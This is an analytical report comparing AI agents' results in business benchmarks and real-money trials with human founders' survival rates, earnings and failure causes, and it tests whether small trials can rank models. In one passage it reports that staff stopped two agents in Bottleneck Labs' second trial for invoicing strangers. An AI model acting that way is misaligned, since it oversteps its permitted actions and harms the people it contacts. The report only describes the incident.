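| Simulation | Compared with | Comparison's score | Best agent score | Agent's share | What a lower agent score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | One person, one run | $844 | $2,218 (average) | 263% | Worse than one particular person |
| MerchantBench | Three novices, one run each | RMB 217,610 | RMB 59,460 (average) | 27% | Worse than the average of three beginners |
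| MerchantBench | Rule-based program | RMB 24,480 | RMB 59,460 (average) | 243% | No gain over simple daily rules |
| EnterpriseArena | Two senior finance professionals | $152.2 million | $78.8 million | 52% | Worse than two specialists at one part of management |
| Business Arena | Best expert-designed strategy | Over $377,000 | $188,488 (average) | Under 50% | Worse than a program by people who knew the market's design |
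| CEO-Bench, July | Rule-based program, best of 24 settings | $15.76 million | $12.63 million (best run) | 80% | Worse than tuned rules with inside information |
| CEO-Bench, July | Estimated ceiling | $2.2 billion | $12.63 million (best run) | 0.6% | Profit remains that nobody has shown how to earn |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Estimated ceiling | About $63,000 | $15,515 (average) | 25% | Worse than the designers' idea of a good strategy |

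Only the MerchantBench and EnterpriseArena results support the claim that agents did worse than people at the same task, and they involve five people in total. MerchantBench also shows why a program is a poor substitute for a person. Its best agent earned more than twice as much as the program but about a quarter as much as the novices, so a comparison with the program alone could have suggested that agents were doing well.

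### From a simulated firm to a real one

Even a good human comparison inside a simulation measures how well someone operates a business under the designers' rules. Simulations mostly leave out the hardest parts of founding one, such as attracting real customers. In MerchantBench, a newly listed product automatically receives orders at a rate based on its real sales history, its price and the shop's rating. In CEO-Bench, a formula determines how many potential customers advertising brings in. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents, which worked outside a simulation, attracted 11 genuine visitors in three days.

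Founders also have to decide what to make, but NovaMind's product is a single quality score that rises when the agent spends money on development. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they found no reliable way to judge ideas for changing a product, and that they left out fundraising, security and legal compliance. Business Arena covers more of a trader's work because it includes permits and competing sellers, but its agents don't face the identity and bot checks that stopped agents in the real trials.

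The designers also decide how difficult the market is. When Chen and colleagues removed NovaMind's competitor in a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task became much easier. A score of $12.63 million therefore can't be used to predict what the same agent would earn with $1 million in a real software market, where nobody knows the equivalent settings.

There is little evidence that success in simulated businesses carries over to real ones. GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench 2, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales in Andon Labs' trial with real customers. The simulation and the trial differed too much in task and length for comparing them to be a proper test.

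The human scores are no more realistic. MerchantBench's three beginners started with RMB 3,000 and finished their first simulated year of trading with an average of RMB 217,610. Few people would expect beginners running a real business to multiply their money more than 70 times in a year.

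## How long do human-founded businesses last, and why do they close?

Nearly a million new business locations with employees open in the United States each year. About 78 percent are still operating after one year, about half after five and about a third after ten. These figures cover far more people than the six who have played the business simulations, but they leave out most one-person businesses and don't show why businesses closed.

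### Survival at one, two, five and ten years

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks which business locations have paid staff each March and publishes the results through its Business Employment Dynamics program. LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year* calculates national rates from the data up to March 2025. The table adds long-run averages from the Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026). The Florida rates, which run to March 2026, come from WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026).

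| Still open after | US, data to March 2025 | US, opened in the year to March 2013 | US average, 1994–2022 | Florida, opened in the year to March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 77.9% | 79.6% | – | 76.6% |
| 2 years | – | 68.9% | 67.7% | 65.5% |
| 5 years | 51.4% | 50.6% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| 10 years | 34.7% | 34.7% | 33.9% | – |

The rates in the first column describe three groups of businesses, which opened in the years to March 2024, 2020 and 2015. The national rates have changed little over time, but closure rates differ widely between industries. In the newest data, 15.6 percent of new retail locations closed within a year, compared with 28.4 percent in the information industry, which includes software and publishing. The agents in the real-money trials mostly sold reports, code checks and other digital services, so the information industry is probably a better comparison for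 them than retail.

Survival also varies with the year a business opens. In Utah, 71.1 percent of businesses that opened in 2008, at the start of a recession, survived their first year, and 42.4 percent survived five years (Jeanfreau, 2025, *Establishment Turnover in Utah*). For businesses that opened in 2017, the figures were 79.2 and 51.0 percent. An agent that starts a business in a bad year should therefore be compared with people who started one in the same year.

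A state where few businesses close in their first year can still have many close within five years. In LendingTree's figures, Washington state has the lowest first-year closure rate in the country, at 17.5 percent, and the highest five-year closure rate, at 57.8 percent.

### Do nine in ten startups fail?

About 65 percent of new businesses with employees close within ten years. Mining has the worst ten-year record of any industry, with 75.5 percent closed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) follows one group for 23 years, by which time 82 percent had closed. Sherwood News (2025) reports that around 13 percent of businesses are still open after three decades. If "startup" means any new business with employees, the saying that 90 percent of startups fail is roughly true after 30 years, when many of the founders will have retired.

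People who quote high failure rates for startups often have venture-backed companies in mind. Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School studied more than 2,000 such companies and told the Wall Street Journal in 2012 that about three-quarters did not return their investors' money. The failure rate depends heavily on the definition of failure. Ghosh estimated that 30 to 40 percent of high-potential startups fail if failure means that investors lose everything, and more than 95 percent if it means missing the projected return.

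### Which businesses the statistics count

A business enters the US series when it first reports a paid employee, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*. The series counts locations rather than companies, so a chain's new branch counts as a new business. Someone who works alone selling online and takes no wage does not appear in it. The SBA Office of Advocacy reports that 29.8 million US small businesses, or 82.3 percent, have no employees. None of the 23 businesses in the short agent trials had employees, so none would have entered the series.

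The series also leaves out businesses that close before their first March, as Jeanfreau points out. A café that hires staff in May and closes in December never appears. If openings are spread evenly over the year, the average business is about six months old when the count begins. The "first-year" rate then covers roughly six to 18 months after opening, so it is a poor guide to a new business's first weeks.

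Chain branches may raise the survival rate, because an established company has more money and experience than a first-time founder. The Bureau of Labor Statistics once tracked only new single-location firms, and of those that started in 1998, 66 percent were open after two years and 44 percent after four. Of the businesses that opened in the year to March 2013, including branches, 55 percent were open after four years. The groups started 15 years apart, so branches may explain only part of the gap.

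British statistics include more very small businesses than American statistics do. The Office for National Statistics counts a business once it registers for value-added tax or a payroll. About 70 percent of the 317,440 businesses that started in 2024 were sole proprietors or had a single employee. Only 38.4 percent of British businesses that started in 2019 survived five years, compared with about half in the United States.

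British businesses seem to do much better in their first year, but the definition of survival explains much of the difference. Lancashire County Council puts the UK's one-year survival rate at 93 to 94 percent. The Office for National Statistics' *Two-year business survival rate* counts a business as surviving if it has staff or sales at any point in the relevant calendar year, so a business that opens in December and closes in January counts as a one-year survivor.

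The British five-year survival rate includes businesses registered by the hundred at a single address, through virtual offices or by foreign online sellers. Many of these businesses soon disappear, and they helped lower five-year survival in the West Midlands to 30.6 percent. The rate leaves out people who trade on too small a scale to register for either tax.

Direct evidence on US businesses without employees also points to lower survival. *The Promise and Peril of Entrepreneurship* (Fairlie, Kroff and colleagues, 2023) combines federal records on startups with and without employees, and concludes that US startups survive less often and create fewer jobs than the usual statistics suggest.

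### People who never get as far as opening

Many would-be founders give up before they have an operating business. In 2005 and 2006, the second Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics, an American survey, recruited 1,214 people who were trying to start a business and interviewed them again each year. After about six years, roughly a third had an operating firm, defined as one whose revenue had covered its costs for at least six months of a year. Nearly half had given up, and the rest were still trying.

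If half of the operating firms then lasted five years, about one in six people who set out to found a business would have succeeded by that standard, so "nine in ten fail" isn't far off for this group. One in six is probably too low, though, because a firm that already covers its costs should last longer than an average new one.

An agent told to found a business is at the same stage as these would-be founders, so they are a closer comparison than owners of shops with staff.

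### The risk of closing falls with age

In statistics, the hazard is the chance that a business open now will close in the next period. It is the number of closures divided by the number of businesses open at the start of the period, not by the number in the original group. Of the US businesses that opened in the year to March 2013, 79.6 percent were still open after one year and 68.9 percent after two. The second-year hazard is the 10.7-point drop divided by 79.6, or 13.4 percent.

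| Year | Still open at the end | Hazard during the year | Still open in a two-type model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 20.4% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 13.4% | 68.2% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 10.9% | 61.0% |
| 4 | 55.3% | 9.9% | 55.5% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 8.5% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 7.7% | 34.4% |

The hazard drops by more than half in five years. Owners may be learning to run their businesses better, but the model in the last column shows that the hazard could fall even if no business improved. It assumes that a quarter of new businesses are weak and have a 60 percent chance of closing each year, while the rest are strong and have a 7.5 percent chance. These chances stay fixed, so the overall hazard falls only because the weak businesses close first.

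These numbers were chosen to fit the real data closely, and they don't rule out learning. Survival rates alone can't show whether closures slow because of learning or because weak businesses close first. The same would be true if an agent started 100 businesses and closures slowed after the first year.

### Businesses whose end nobody has seen

Of the 75,380 Florida locations that opened in the year to March 2021, 34,036 were still open in March 2026. We know they lasted at least five years, but not how long they will last. Statisticians call this censoring. An average lifetime calculated from only the closed businesses would be too low, because it would leave out the longest-lived ones.

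Censoring is a bigger problem in agent trials because testers usually end them. Suppose ten businesses start together and all ten are still open after 30 days, when the testers stop four of them for lack of money. Two of the remaining six close by day 90.

The 90-day survival rate is 40 percent if the four stopped businesses count as failures and 80 percent if they count as survivors. The usual solution is to count each business only while it is under observation. All ten survived the first 30 days, and four of the six still under observation survived the next 60, so the estimate is 67 percent.

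This works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to a business's prospects. In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, staff stopped two agents early for invoicing strangers. Those two agents' businesses probably had worse prospects than the others, so leaving them out would make the agents look better than they were.

### Turning a one-year rate into a 90-day rate

No official series gives a 90-day survival rate, so anyone who wants one for comparison with a short trial has to estimate it. The simplest method assumes that the hazard is the same every day. If 77.9 percent of businesses survive 365 days, the share that survives 90 days is:

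0.779^(90/365) ≈ 0.940

About 94 percent would survive. By the same method, 99.8 percent would survive over 77 hours, the length of Make Me a Million-Bench.

A constant hazard is a poor assumption. Applied to longer periods, it predicts that 29 percent of businesses will survive five years and 8 percent will survive ten, when the real figures are about 51 and 35 percent. (It also roughly reproduces the claim that nine in ten fail.)

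The 6 percent estimate for closures in the first 90 days could be too low or too high. It is too low if the risk of closing is highest on the first day and falls steadily, but many founders start with some savings and won't give up in the first month, which could make it too high. In *Organizational Mortality* (1990), Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler found that the risk for new German businesses was low at first, rose to a peak and then fell.

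The British figures are consistent with a low early risk. If openings are spread evenly over the year, the average new British business has to last only about six months to count as a one-year survivor, and 6 or 7 percent fail to. If the US closure rate were constant over time, about 12 percent of new businesses there would close in six months. However, British owners may be slow to cancel a registration, which would hide some early closures.

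Surviving 90 days is an easy test, whatever the exact survival rate. If each business had a 94 percent chance of surviving, all fifteen businesses in a trial would survive about 40 percent of the time. An agent can also keep a website online for almost nothing, even if nobody buys from it.

### Closing is not always failing

LendingTree calls every closure a failure, although according to its method notes, a company that closes a location may still operate elsewhere. WFTV is more careful and points out that the figures do not show why a location closed. An owner might retire, sell the business, take a better job or finish a temporary project.

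In *Redefining Business Success* (2003), Brian Headd, an economist at the Small Business Administration, used a Census Bureau survey that asked the owners of closed businesses whether the business had been successful when it closed. About a third said it had.

If that share applied at the newest US survival rates, then of 100 new businesses, roughly 51 would still be open after five years, 16 would have closed but be considered successes by their owners, and 32 or 33 would have closed unsuccessfully. By this definition, about a third of new businesses fail within five years, although about half close.

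The estimate is rough because Headd's data come from the 1990s and owners may remember a closed business as more successful than its accounts would show. It also counts every open business as a success, although some owners keep going for years while earning less than they would in a job.

The same distinction applies to agents' results. Closing a business with no prospects after three days and saving most of the money can be good management, but it would count as a failure under a survival score.

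### What founders say went wrong

CB Insights, a company that sells data on startups, has published the best-known list of reasons startups fail. For the 2021 edition, it read 111 accounts of failed startups by founders, investors or journalists. The most common reasons were running out of cash or failing to raise more (38 percent of cases), a lack of market need (35 percent), competition (20 percent), a flawed business model (19 percent) and legal or regulatory problems (18 percent).

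The ranking of reasons for closing varies between analyses. In an earlier edition, based on 101 accounts, lack of market need ranked first at 42 percent, and running out of cash was at 29 percent. In a later analysis of 431 venture-backed companies that had closed since 2023, running out of capital rose to 70 percent, ahead of poor product-market fit at 43 percent. The change may be partly because investors had become much more cautious, but the samples also differed.

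"Ran out of cash" explains very little in any of these lists, because nearly every company that fails runs out of money in the end. The money may have run out because customers did not want the product, or because the company spent too much on advertising. Investors may keep a company with either problem alive in good times, then stop when money is tight.

The percentages in the 2021 edition add up to 195, so the average startup had about two listed causes. The list doesn't show which one mattered more. The accounts may also be biased, since a founder who hopes to raise money again has a reason to blame the market rather than the team. Many founders also never write about their failure.

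The most serious problem is that the lists cover only startups that failed. If 35 percent of failed startups had launched without checking that anyone wanted the product, and 35 percent of successful startups had done the same, skipping that check would not explain the failures.

Tom Eisenmann, a professor at Harvard Business School, avoided this problem by surveying the chief executives of 470 young companies, including ones that were doing well. He compared their answers with how much the shares bought by early investors had risen or fallen in value. This method can show which habits are more common in struggling companies, but it depends on executives' own accounts, and a habit could be a result of doing badly rather than a cause.

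Eisenmann's *Why Startups Fail* (2021) calls it a "false start" when founders rush to build a product before finding out what customers need. Agents seem prone to this too, judging by the services that nobody bought in Bottleneck Labs' second trial.

The Global Entrepreneurship Monitor covers ordinary businesses as well as startups with investors. It surveys at least 2,000 adults a year in each participating country and asks those who have recently left a business for the main reason they left. In the years before the pandemic, roughly three in ten typically said the business was unprofitable. Others mentioned trouble getting finance, family reasons, retirement, a sale or another job.

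Asking for one main reason avoids the double counting in CB Insights' lists, but "not profitable" is nearly as vague as "ran out of cash". Some of these owners left businesses that carried on without them, so not all of their answers are about closures.

### Do agents fail for the same reasons?

Lack of demand is a familiar problem for founders, and surely for agents too. But it is hard to tell whether demand is lacking when an agent has had as few visitors as the agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial. Human founders can also wrongly conclude that a product had no market when few people had seen it.

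Many human founders also struggle to reach customers. CB Insights' 2021 list has no separate category for this, so some of these cases may appear under lack of market need or running out of cash. The agents' difficulties differed partly from those of human founders, since a person would have faced Andon Labs' ban on contacting strangers but not the bot checks that stopped Saul.

Blocked accounts are much less of a problem for human founders than for agents. Marketplaces do suspend human sellers, sometimes unfairly, but a person, unlike an agent, has a legal identity and can usually prove it.

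An agent that gradually does less looks more like a human founder, since nearly half of the would-be founders in the Panel Study eventually gave up. In MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues measured how often each agent did something useful when it had the chance. For Qwen3.7-Max in the ReAct harness, the share fell from 68 percent in the first quarter of the simulated year to 23 percent in the last. Its remaining actions were increasingly checks on suppliers, and it did little to find new products.

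The three human players, by contrast, acted in every decision window. But they played for only five days, as participants in a study. A founder who has gone a year without a wage has many more reasons to lose interest, so MerchantBench probably makes people look more persistent than they are. People also stop for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as getting tired or finding a better use for their time.

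Forgetting decisions is partly a problem specific to agents. In MerchantBench, Qwen3.7-Max got an end date wrong, a mistake that a shopkeeper with a calendar is unlikely to make. Agents also failed to follow up on bad results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept selling products after customers had returned them for refunds, whereas the human players said they would remove a popular but risky product and look for a similar one.

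In another failure in the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. The theory was wrong because each product in the simulation attracted its own demand, but the agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. It remembered its mistaken plan and followed it for most of a year, as human owners sometimes do.

Some common reasons people close businesses hardly apply to agents. An agent does not retire, fall out with a co-founder or leave for a better job. An agent could therefore match the US five-year survival rate and still fail more often than people do. If all of its closures were failures, about 49 of every 100 businesses would have failed, compared with about 32 for human owners on Headd's estimate.

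## How much do founders earn, and how uneven are the results?

A business can stay open for years while paying its owner less than an ordinary job would. During the 2008–2009 recession, the incomes of college-educated Americans who had long been self-employed fell by about half in real estate and a third in construction. Yet Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, found no rise in the share of owners who gave up self-employment, even in the worst-hit industries, so survival rates would have reflected almost none of those losses.

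Low pay is common in good years too. Among Americans who worked for themselves in at least 12 of the 16 years from 2000 to 2015, about 57 percent earned less than employees with similar education, skills and backgrounds.

### Owners and employees

Older surveys suggested that most owners would have earned more in a job. *Does entrepreneurship pay?* (Hamilton, 2000) compared self-employed American men with male employees, using a 1980s household survey. Among men with ten years in business, median earnings were 35 percent lower than in paid work. The gap was similar whether Hamilton measured business income as profit, as the money the owner took out, or as that money plus any growth in the value of the business. He also found no sign that less able workers were choosing self-employment, so he concluded that many owners accept lower pay in return for being their own boss.

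The median doesn't depend on how much the most successful owners earn, and surveys often miss those owners. Bhandari and colleagues instead used US tax and social security records, which cover nearly everyone. The table shows yearly income from all work, in 2012 dollars.

| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $5,900 | $14,000 |
| 25th percentile | $12,700 | $24,800 |
| Median | $29,000 | $41,400 |
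| 75th percentile | $78,400 | $65,300 |
| 90th percentile | $193,300 | $100,100 |
| Mean | $88,600 | $56,400 |

The average owner earned 57 percent more than the average employee, but the median owner earned 30 percent less. More than three-quarters of owners earned less than the average for owners. About a fifth of owners had incomes above $100,000, and they received 80 percent of all owners' income, according to Horwich (2025), *Tax data reveal rewards and risks of self-employment*.

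These figures leave out very small ventures because Bhandari and colleagues counted people as self-employed only in years when they made or lost more than $5,000 from business. None of the 23 businesses in the short agent trials made or lost that much, and neither would a person who spends $300 on a web shop and gives up after a month. The median for everyone who tries to sell something is therefore probably well below $29,000.

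The records on new founders are closer to the agent trials. Nearly all the founders had a positive income on their personal tax returns, but most of their businesses reported a loss in the first year. This makes it less surprising that none of the 23 agent businesses made a profit within three days. A tax loss isn't always a cash loss, however, because owners can often deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it.

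Owners can also hide income more easily than employees. US government statisticians assume a misreporting rate of 46 percent for unincorporated businesses in the national accounts. Åstebro and Chen (2014), in *The entrepreneurial earnings puzzle*, estimated from a household survey that entrepreneurs earn 4 percent less than employees on average. After correcting for hidden income, they estimated that entrepreneurs earn at least 42 percent more, but warned that this estimate rests on "unpalatable" assumptions. An agent's bank records show every sale, so comparing them with people's reported incomes would favor the agent.

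### What owners earn on their money

Part of an owner's income is pay for work, and part is a return on the money in the business. In *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen (2002) estimated that the return on American private companies was no higher than the return on shares in public companies. They called this a puzzle, because many owners have most of their wealth in a single company and should want extra return for the risk. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, a review by Åstebro, Herz and colleagues (2014), reports that they thought the extra return should have been at least 10 percent a year.

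The result depended partly on the period, because public shares did unusually well in the 1990s. *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited* (Kartashova, 2014) applied the same method to later data and found that private companies had much higher returns than public ones from 1999 to 2007. The two were closer again from 2008 to 2010. A comparison between an agent's yearly return and human owners' returns should therefore use the same years for both. It should also include what the starting money would have earned in an index fund, since a business that returns 3 percent in a year beats the do-nothing baseline but may not have been worth running.

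### Venture-backed founders and inventors

Founders with venture capital have much more uneven results than ordinary owners. They usually take a low salary and a share of the company, which pays off only if the company is sold or goes public. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) studied about 22,000 such startups from 1987 to 2008. The founders' shares were worth an average of $5.8 million at exit, but in almost three-quarters of companies they were worth nothing.

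*Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with about 96,000 companies and estimated what each founder received after tax. The average was $7.2 million, and 84 percent of founders received nothing. In 74 percent of cases, the founders as a group got nothing, either because the company failed or because investors were entitled to all the proceeds. When there was money for founders, each founder still had a 38 percent chance of having left without shares, so only 16 percent were paid (0.26 × 0.62).

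The 84 percent figure may be somewhat too high, because Azevedo and colleagues assumed that founders who left early received nothing. Some had sold their shares privately, and several of Facebook's founders became rich despite leaving before it went public. But startup databases tend to miss companies that failed quietly, which would make the figure too low.

How attractive these payoffs look depends on how a person feels about risk. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that someone who cared only about the average payoff would give up as much as $460,000 a year in salary to be a founder, while someone with moderate risk aversion would give up at most $60,000.

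Independent inventors face similar odds with much less money. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003) followed 1,091 inventions, of which only 75 reached the market. Sixty percent of those lost money, while six had returns above 1,400 percent. Only about 30 inventions, or 3 percent of the total, at least broke even. Yet someone who had invested in all 1,091 would have earned 11.4 percent a year, because the few successes were so large.

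Results are uneven among ordinary companies too. Åstebro, Herz and colleagues cite a study of 510,654 American businesses that started in 1996. Six years later, more than half had closed, and fewer than 10 percent had yearly sales above $1 million. But 175 of the original businesses, or 0.03 percent, had sales above $100 million.

### The average founder and the typical founder

Venture-backed founders' payoffs are extremely heavy-tailed, meaning that the odds of a very large payoff fall only slowly as its size increases. Among founders who received anything, the 90th percentile payoff was $66 million and the 99th was $621 million, so a payoff about nine times as large was only ten times as rare.

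Economists often describe such a tail with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of people who receive more than an amount *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). The smaller α is, the more of the total goes to the people at the top. Azevedo and colleagues estimated α at 1.03 for founders with payoffs above $100 million. At that value, about 9 percent of the founders who make more than $100 million also make more than $1 billion, compared with 0.1 percent if α were 3. The estimate is also just above 1, the value at or below which the distribution has no finite average.

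Suppose 100 people each start a business with $1,000. Sixty lose $700, thirty make $200, nine make $2,000 and one makes $60,000. Together they make $42,000, or $420 each on average, but the median founder loses $700. Two agents each start 100 businesses with $1,000 per business. The cautious agent loses $100 on every business. The bold agent loses $1,000 on each of 97 businesses and makes $50,000 on each of the other three.

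| | Human founders | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median result | −$700 | −$100 | −$1,000 |
| Mean result | +$420 | −$100 | +$530 |
| Share that made money | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Chance of beating a randomly chosen founder | – | 60% | 3% |

The cautious agent never makes a profit but still does better than the median founder, while the bold agent has a higher mean result than founders do, even though it nearly always loses everything. A company could truthfully advertise either agent as better than human founders by choosing which comparison to publish.

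Which comparison matters depends on who is paying. An investor who can fund hundreds of businesses should care mostly about the mean, and would prefer the bold agent. Someone who hands an agent their savings to start a single business would be much safer with the cautious one, and safer still keeping the money. Leaving out the one founder who made $60,000 would put the cautious agent ahead on the mean as well, because the other 99 lose an average of $182. (A small trial can easily contain no such founder at all.)

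### The value of being able to quit

Comparing owners' and employees' incomes in a single year can make founding a business look worse than it is. In *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, Manso (2016) argued that starting a business is partly an experiment. The founder can return to a job if it goes badly or continue for decades if it goes well.

For example, suppose a job pays $50,000 a year. A new business has a one in four chance of paying its owner $90,000 a year and otherwise pays $30,000. The expected income in the first year is $45,000, so the job looks better. Over ten years the job pays $500,000. A founder who quits a bad business after one year makes $900,000 if the business is good and $480,000 if it isn't:

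0.25 × $900,000 + 0.75 × $480,000 = $585,000

The typical founder in this example still loses, but only $20,000 over ten years. A founder who could never quit would expect to make $450,000, so the whole advantage comes from being able to quit.

Manso tested the idea on an American survey that followed the same people for decades. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, the sample had 5,415 people, and almost 52 percent of their periods of self-employment lasted less than two years. People who had tried self-employment earned slightly more over their lifetimes than people who never had. Dillon and Stanton (2017) likewise found that for the median male worker, the option to return to paid work turned an expected loss from self-employment into a gain.

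Bhandari and colleagues doubt that the option to quit is what mainly protects founders. If it were, people who move in and out of self-employment should have a different pattern of income risk from people who stay in it, and they find no such difference in tax records. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that people take the risk because they can quit, but a weaker one to Manso's point about averages, since someone who leaves a bad business after a year loses less than someone who keeps it.

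The option to stop is valuable only to founders who use it, and many don't. Åstebro, Herz and colleagues describe 820 Canadian inventors who paid an advisory center to assess their ideas. Of those the center told to stop, half kept spending time on the project and almost a third kept spending money, which later produced little or nothing.

An agent can drop a bad idea and put its remaining money into another, though it can't go back to a job as a founder can. A trial that gives each agent one business and closes it after a few days leaves out most of the value of switching ideas. The best human comparison for an agent with $1,000 and permission to try several ideas would be founders who could also try several.

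### Founders who received money by lottery

The people in these studies chose to start a business and mostly found the money themselves, whereas agents in trials get their money from the testers. Two experiments gave money to human owners in a similar way and chose at least some of the recipients at random, so comparing the randomly chosen recipients with the people who missed out shows the effect of the money.

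Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff studied about 400 very small businesses in Sri Lanka, such as grocery stalls and clothes makers (*Returns to Capital in Microenterprises*, 2008). None had paid employees, and each had at most about $1,000 of equipment and stock. A lottery gave some owners the equivalent of $100 or $200, in cash or in equipment and stock of their choice. The researchers then surveyed the businesses every three months for two years. On average, each $100 raised profit by about $5 a month, a return of 55 to 63 percent a year, far above local interest rates. The grants raised profits only in businesses owned by men.

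Even at that exceptional return of 5 percent a month, $1,000 would have earned only about $5 in the short time Make Me a Million-Bench ran. The Sri Lankan owners already had a working business with regular customers when they received the money. This makes them a better comparison for Bottleneck Labs' agent Saul, which took over an existing app, than for agents that have to find an idea and a first customer.

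Nigeria's YouWiN! competition included people who had not yet started a business. Nearly 24,000 people applied for grants averaging about $50,000 (McKenzie 2017, *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*). The organizers gave grants to the applicants with the highest-scoring plans, then drew 729 more winners by lottery from 1,841 semi-finalists. Winners received the money in installments as they met simple targets.

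Three years later, winners who had applied with a new business were 37 percentage points more likely to be running one than those who lost the lottery. For winners who already had a business, the difference was 20 points. Winning also raised sales and profits, and made a business over 20 points more likely to have ten or more workers. McKenzie attributes most of this to the extra equipment and staff the grants paid for.

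In a later study of the same competition, McKenzie and Dario Sansone compared expert judges' scores for the business plans with the businesses' results three years on. The scores did not predict survival, employment, sales or profits, and machine-learning methods did little better. An excellent business plan is therefore only weak evidence that the agent that wrote it can run the business.

Neither experiment sets a target for an agent's web shop. In Sri Lanka and Nigeria, many owners had customers nearby but could not borrow enough to serve them, so extra money was unusually productive. The agents in the real-money trials had enough money for at least some advertising, but very few people wanted to buy from them. The owners also made their living from their businesses and knew their neighborhoods, while a web shop competes with sellers everywhere.

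The experiments measured how much profit a grant added by comparing owners who got one with similar owners who didn't. An agent trial usually measures how much money is left at the end. The equivalent experiment would run the same agent with and without the extra $1,000.

### Apps, web shops and digital products

Small online businesses are the closest match for what agents build, but the evidence on their income is poor. Much of it comes from companies that sell tools to online sellers. Jungle Scout, which sells research software to Amazon sellers, surveys sellers regularly, and more than half typically say they made a profit within a year. People who lost money and left are unlikely to answer, and those who do answer may not count their own time as a cost. Jungle Scout also has a commercial reason to make selling on Amazon look attractive.

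A marketplace's own accounts are more reliable, though they give only averages. Etsy, where people sell handmade goods and digital files such as printable planners, handled about $11 billion of sales in 2024 and had about 5.6 million active sellers at the end of the year. The average seller took in just under $2,000, before fees and materials. Amazon's figure of more than $375,000 per US seller is nearly 200 times as high. Many Etsy sellers are hobbyists, while Amazon's sellers include large companies, so an agent's sales could look respectable compared with Etsy's average and negligible compared with Amazon's. If sales on Etsy are as uneven as founders' incomes elsewhere, the median seller takes in much less than $2,000.

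The most useful figures for apps come from RevenueCat, which sells subscription management software. Its *State of Subscription Apps 2024* uses payment records from about 29,000 apps, so it doesn't depend on what developers choose to report. A year after launch, the median app made less than $50 a month. About 17 percent of apps reached $1,000 a month, and the top 5 percent made 200 times as much as the bottom quarter.

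These figures probably still overstate what a typical developer earns. They cover only apps whose makers finished the product and set up RevenueCat's tools to charge for it. They also count revenue before subtracting advertising, the app stores' commission and the developer's time. Saul earned no new revenue in 24 hours, but $50 a month is less than $2 a day, so most human developers with a small subscription app would probably have had a similar result.

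Downloads also drop steeply below the most popular apps. *Inferring App Demand from Publicly Available Data* (Rajiv Garg and Rahul Telang, 2013) estimates that the top paid iPhone app had about 150 times as many downloads as the app ranked 200th. Both apps were among the most successful of several hundred thousand, so the gap between the top app and a typical one was far larger.

All of these sources miss people who gave up before they had a shop or an app to count.

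## How many businesses must be run to tell skill from luck?

Founders' results vary so much that a few businesses are very weak evidence of a founder's ability, and the same may be true of agents. Make Me a Million-Bench ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second based on five businesses each. Andon Labs published the loss for every business, so anyone can check how well the results support that ranking.

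### Testing first place against second

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses, smallest first | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 |
| Average loss | $89.40 | $202.60 |
| Standard deviation | $95.40 | $171.00 |

Astra lost about $113 less per business. Whether luck could explain this difference depends on how much losses vary among businesses run by the same model, which the standard deviation measures. Calculating it means subtracting the average loss from each loss, squaring the results, adding them up, dividing the sum by one less than the number of businesses, and taking the square root.

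The standard error is the amount by which the difference between the two averages would typically vary if Andon Labs repeated the trial:

√(95.4²/5 + 171.0²/5) ≈ $88

The difference of $113 is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if two equally good models would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. With five businesses each, the difference would have to be about 2.4 standard errors. The results are consistent with anything from Astra losing $325 less per business than Fable to losing $99 more.

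A simpler check gives the same answer. These ten losses can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and 64 of those produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, so chance alone would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time. Much of the gap comes from one business, Same Day Funeral Programs. Without it, Fable's average loss is $128 and the gap shrinks to $38.

Astra's lead over third-placed Gemini 4 Neon is harder to attribute to luck. Only 4 of the 252 ways to divide their losses between the two models (1.6 percent) give a gap as large. With three pairs of models to compare, the figure should be below 1.7 percent, so this result only just passes. But the test shows only that Astra reliably loses less money than Neon under these rules. Astra sold nothing, so this may reflect caution more than business skill.

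### How many businesses would be enough

A standard formula estimates how many businesses each model would need:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which means the trial would detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. With Fable's standard deviation of $171 and a difference of $100, the formula gives 46. Correcting for the fact that σ is an estimate raises this to about 47.

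| Difference to detect, per business | Businesses needed per model |
|---|---|
| $50 | 185 |
| $100 | 47 |
| $200 | 13 |
| $345 | 5 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many businesses. With five businesses per model, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about $345 or more, which is larger than any model's average loss.

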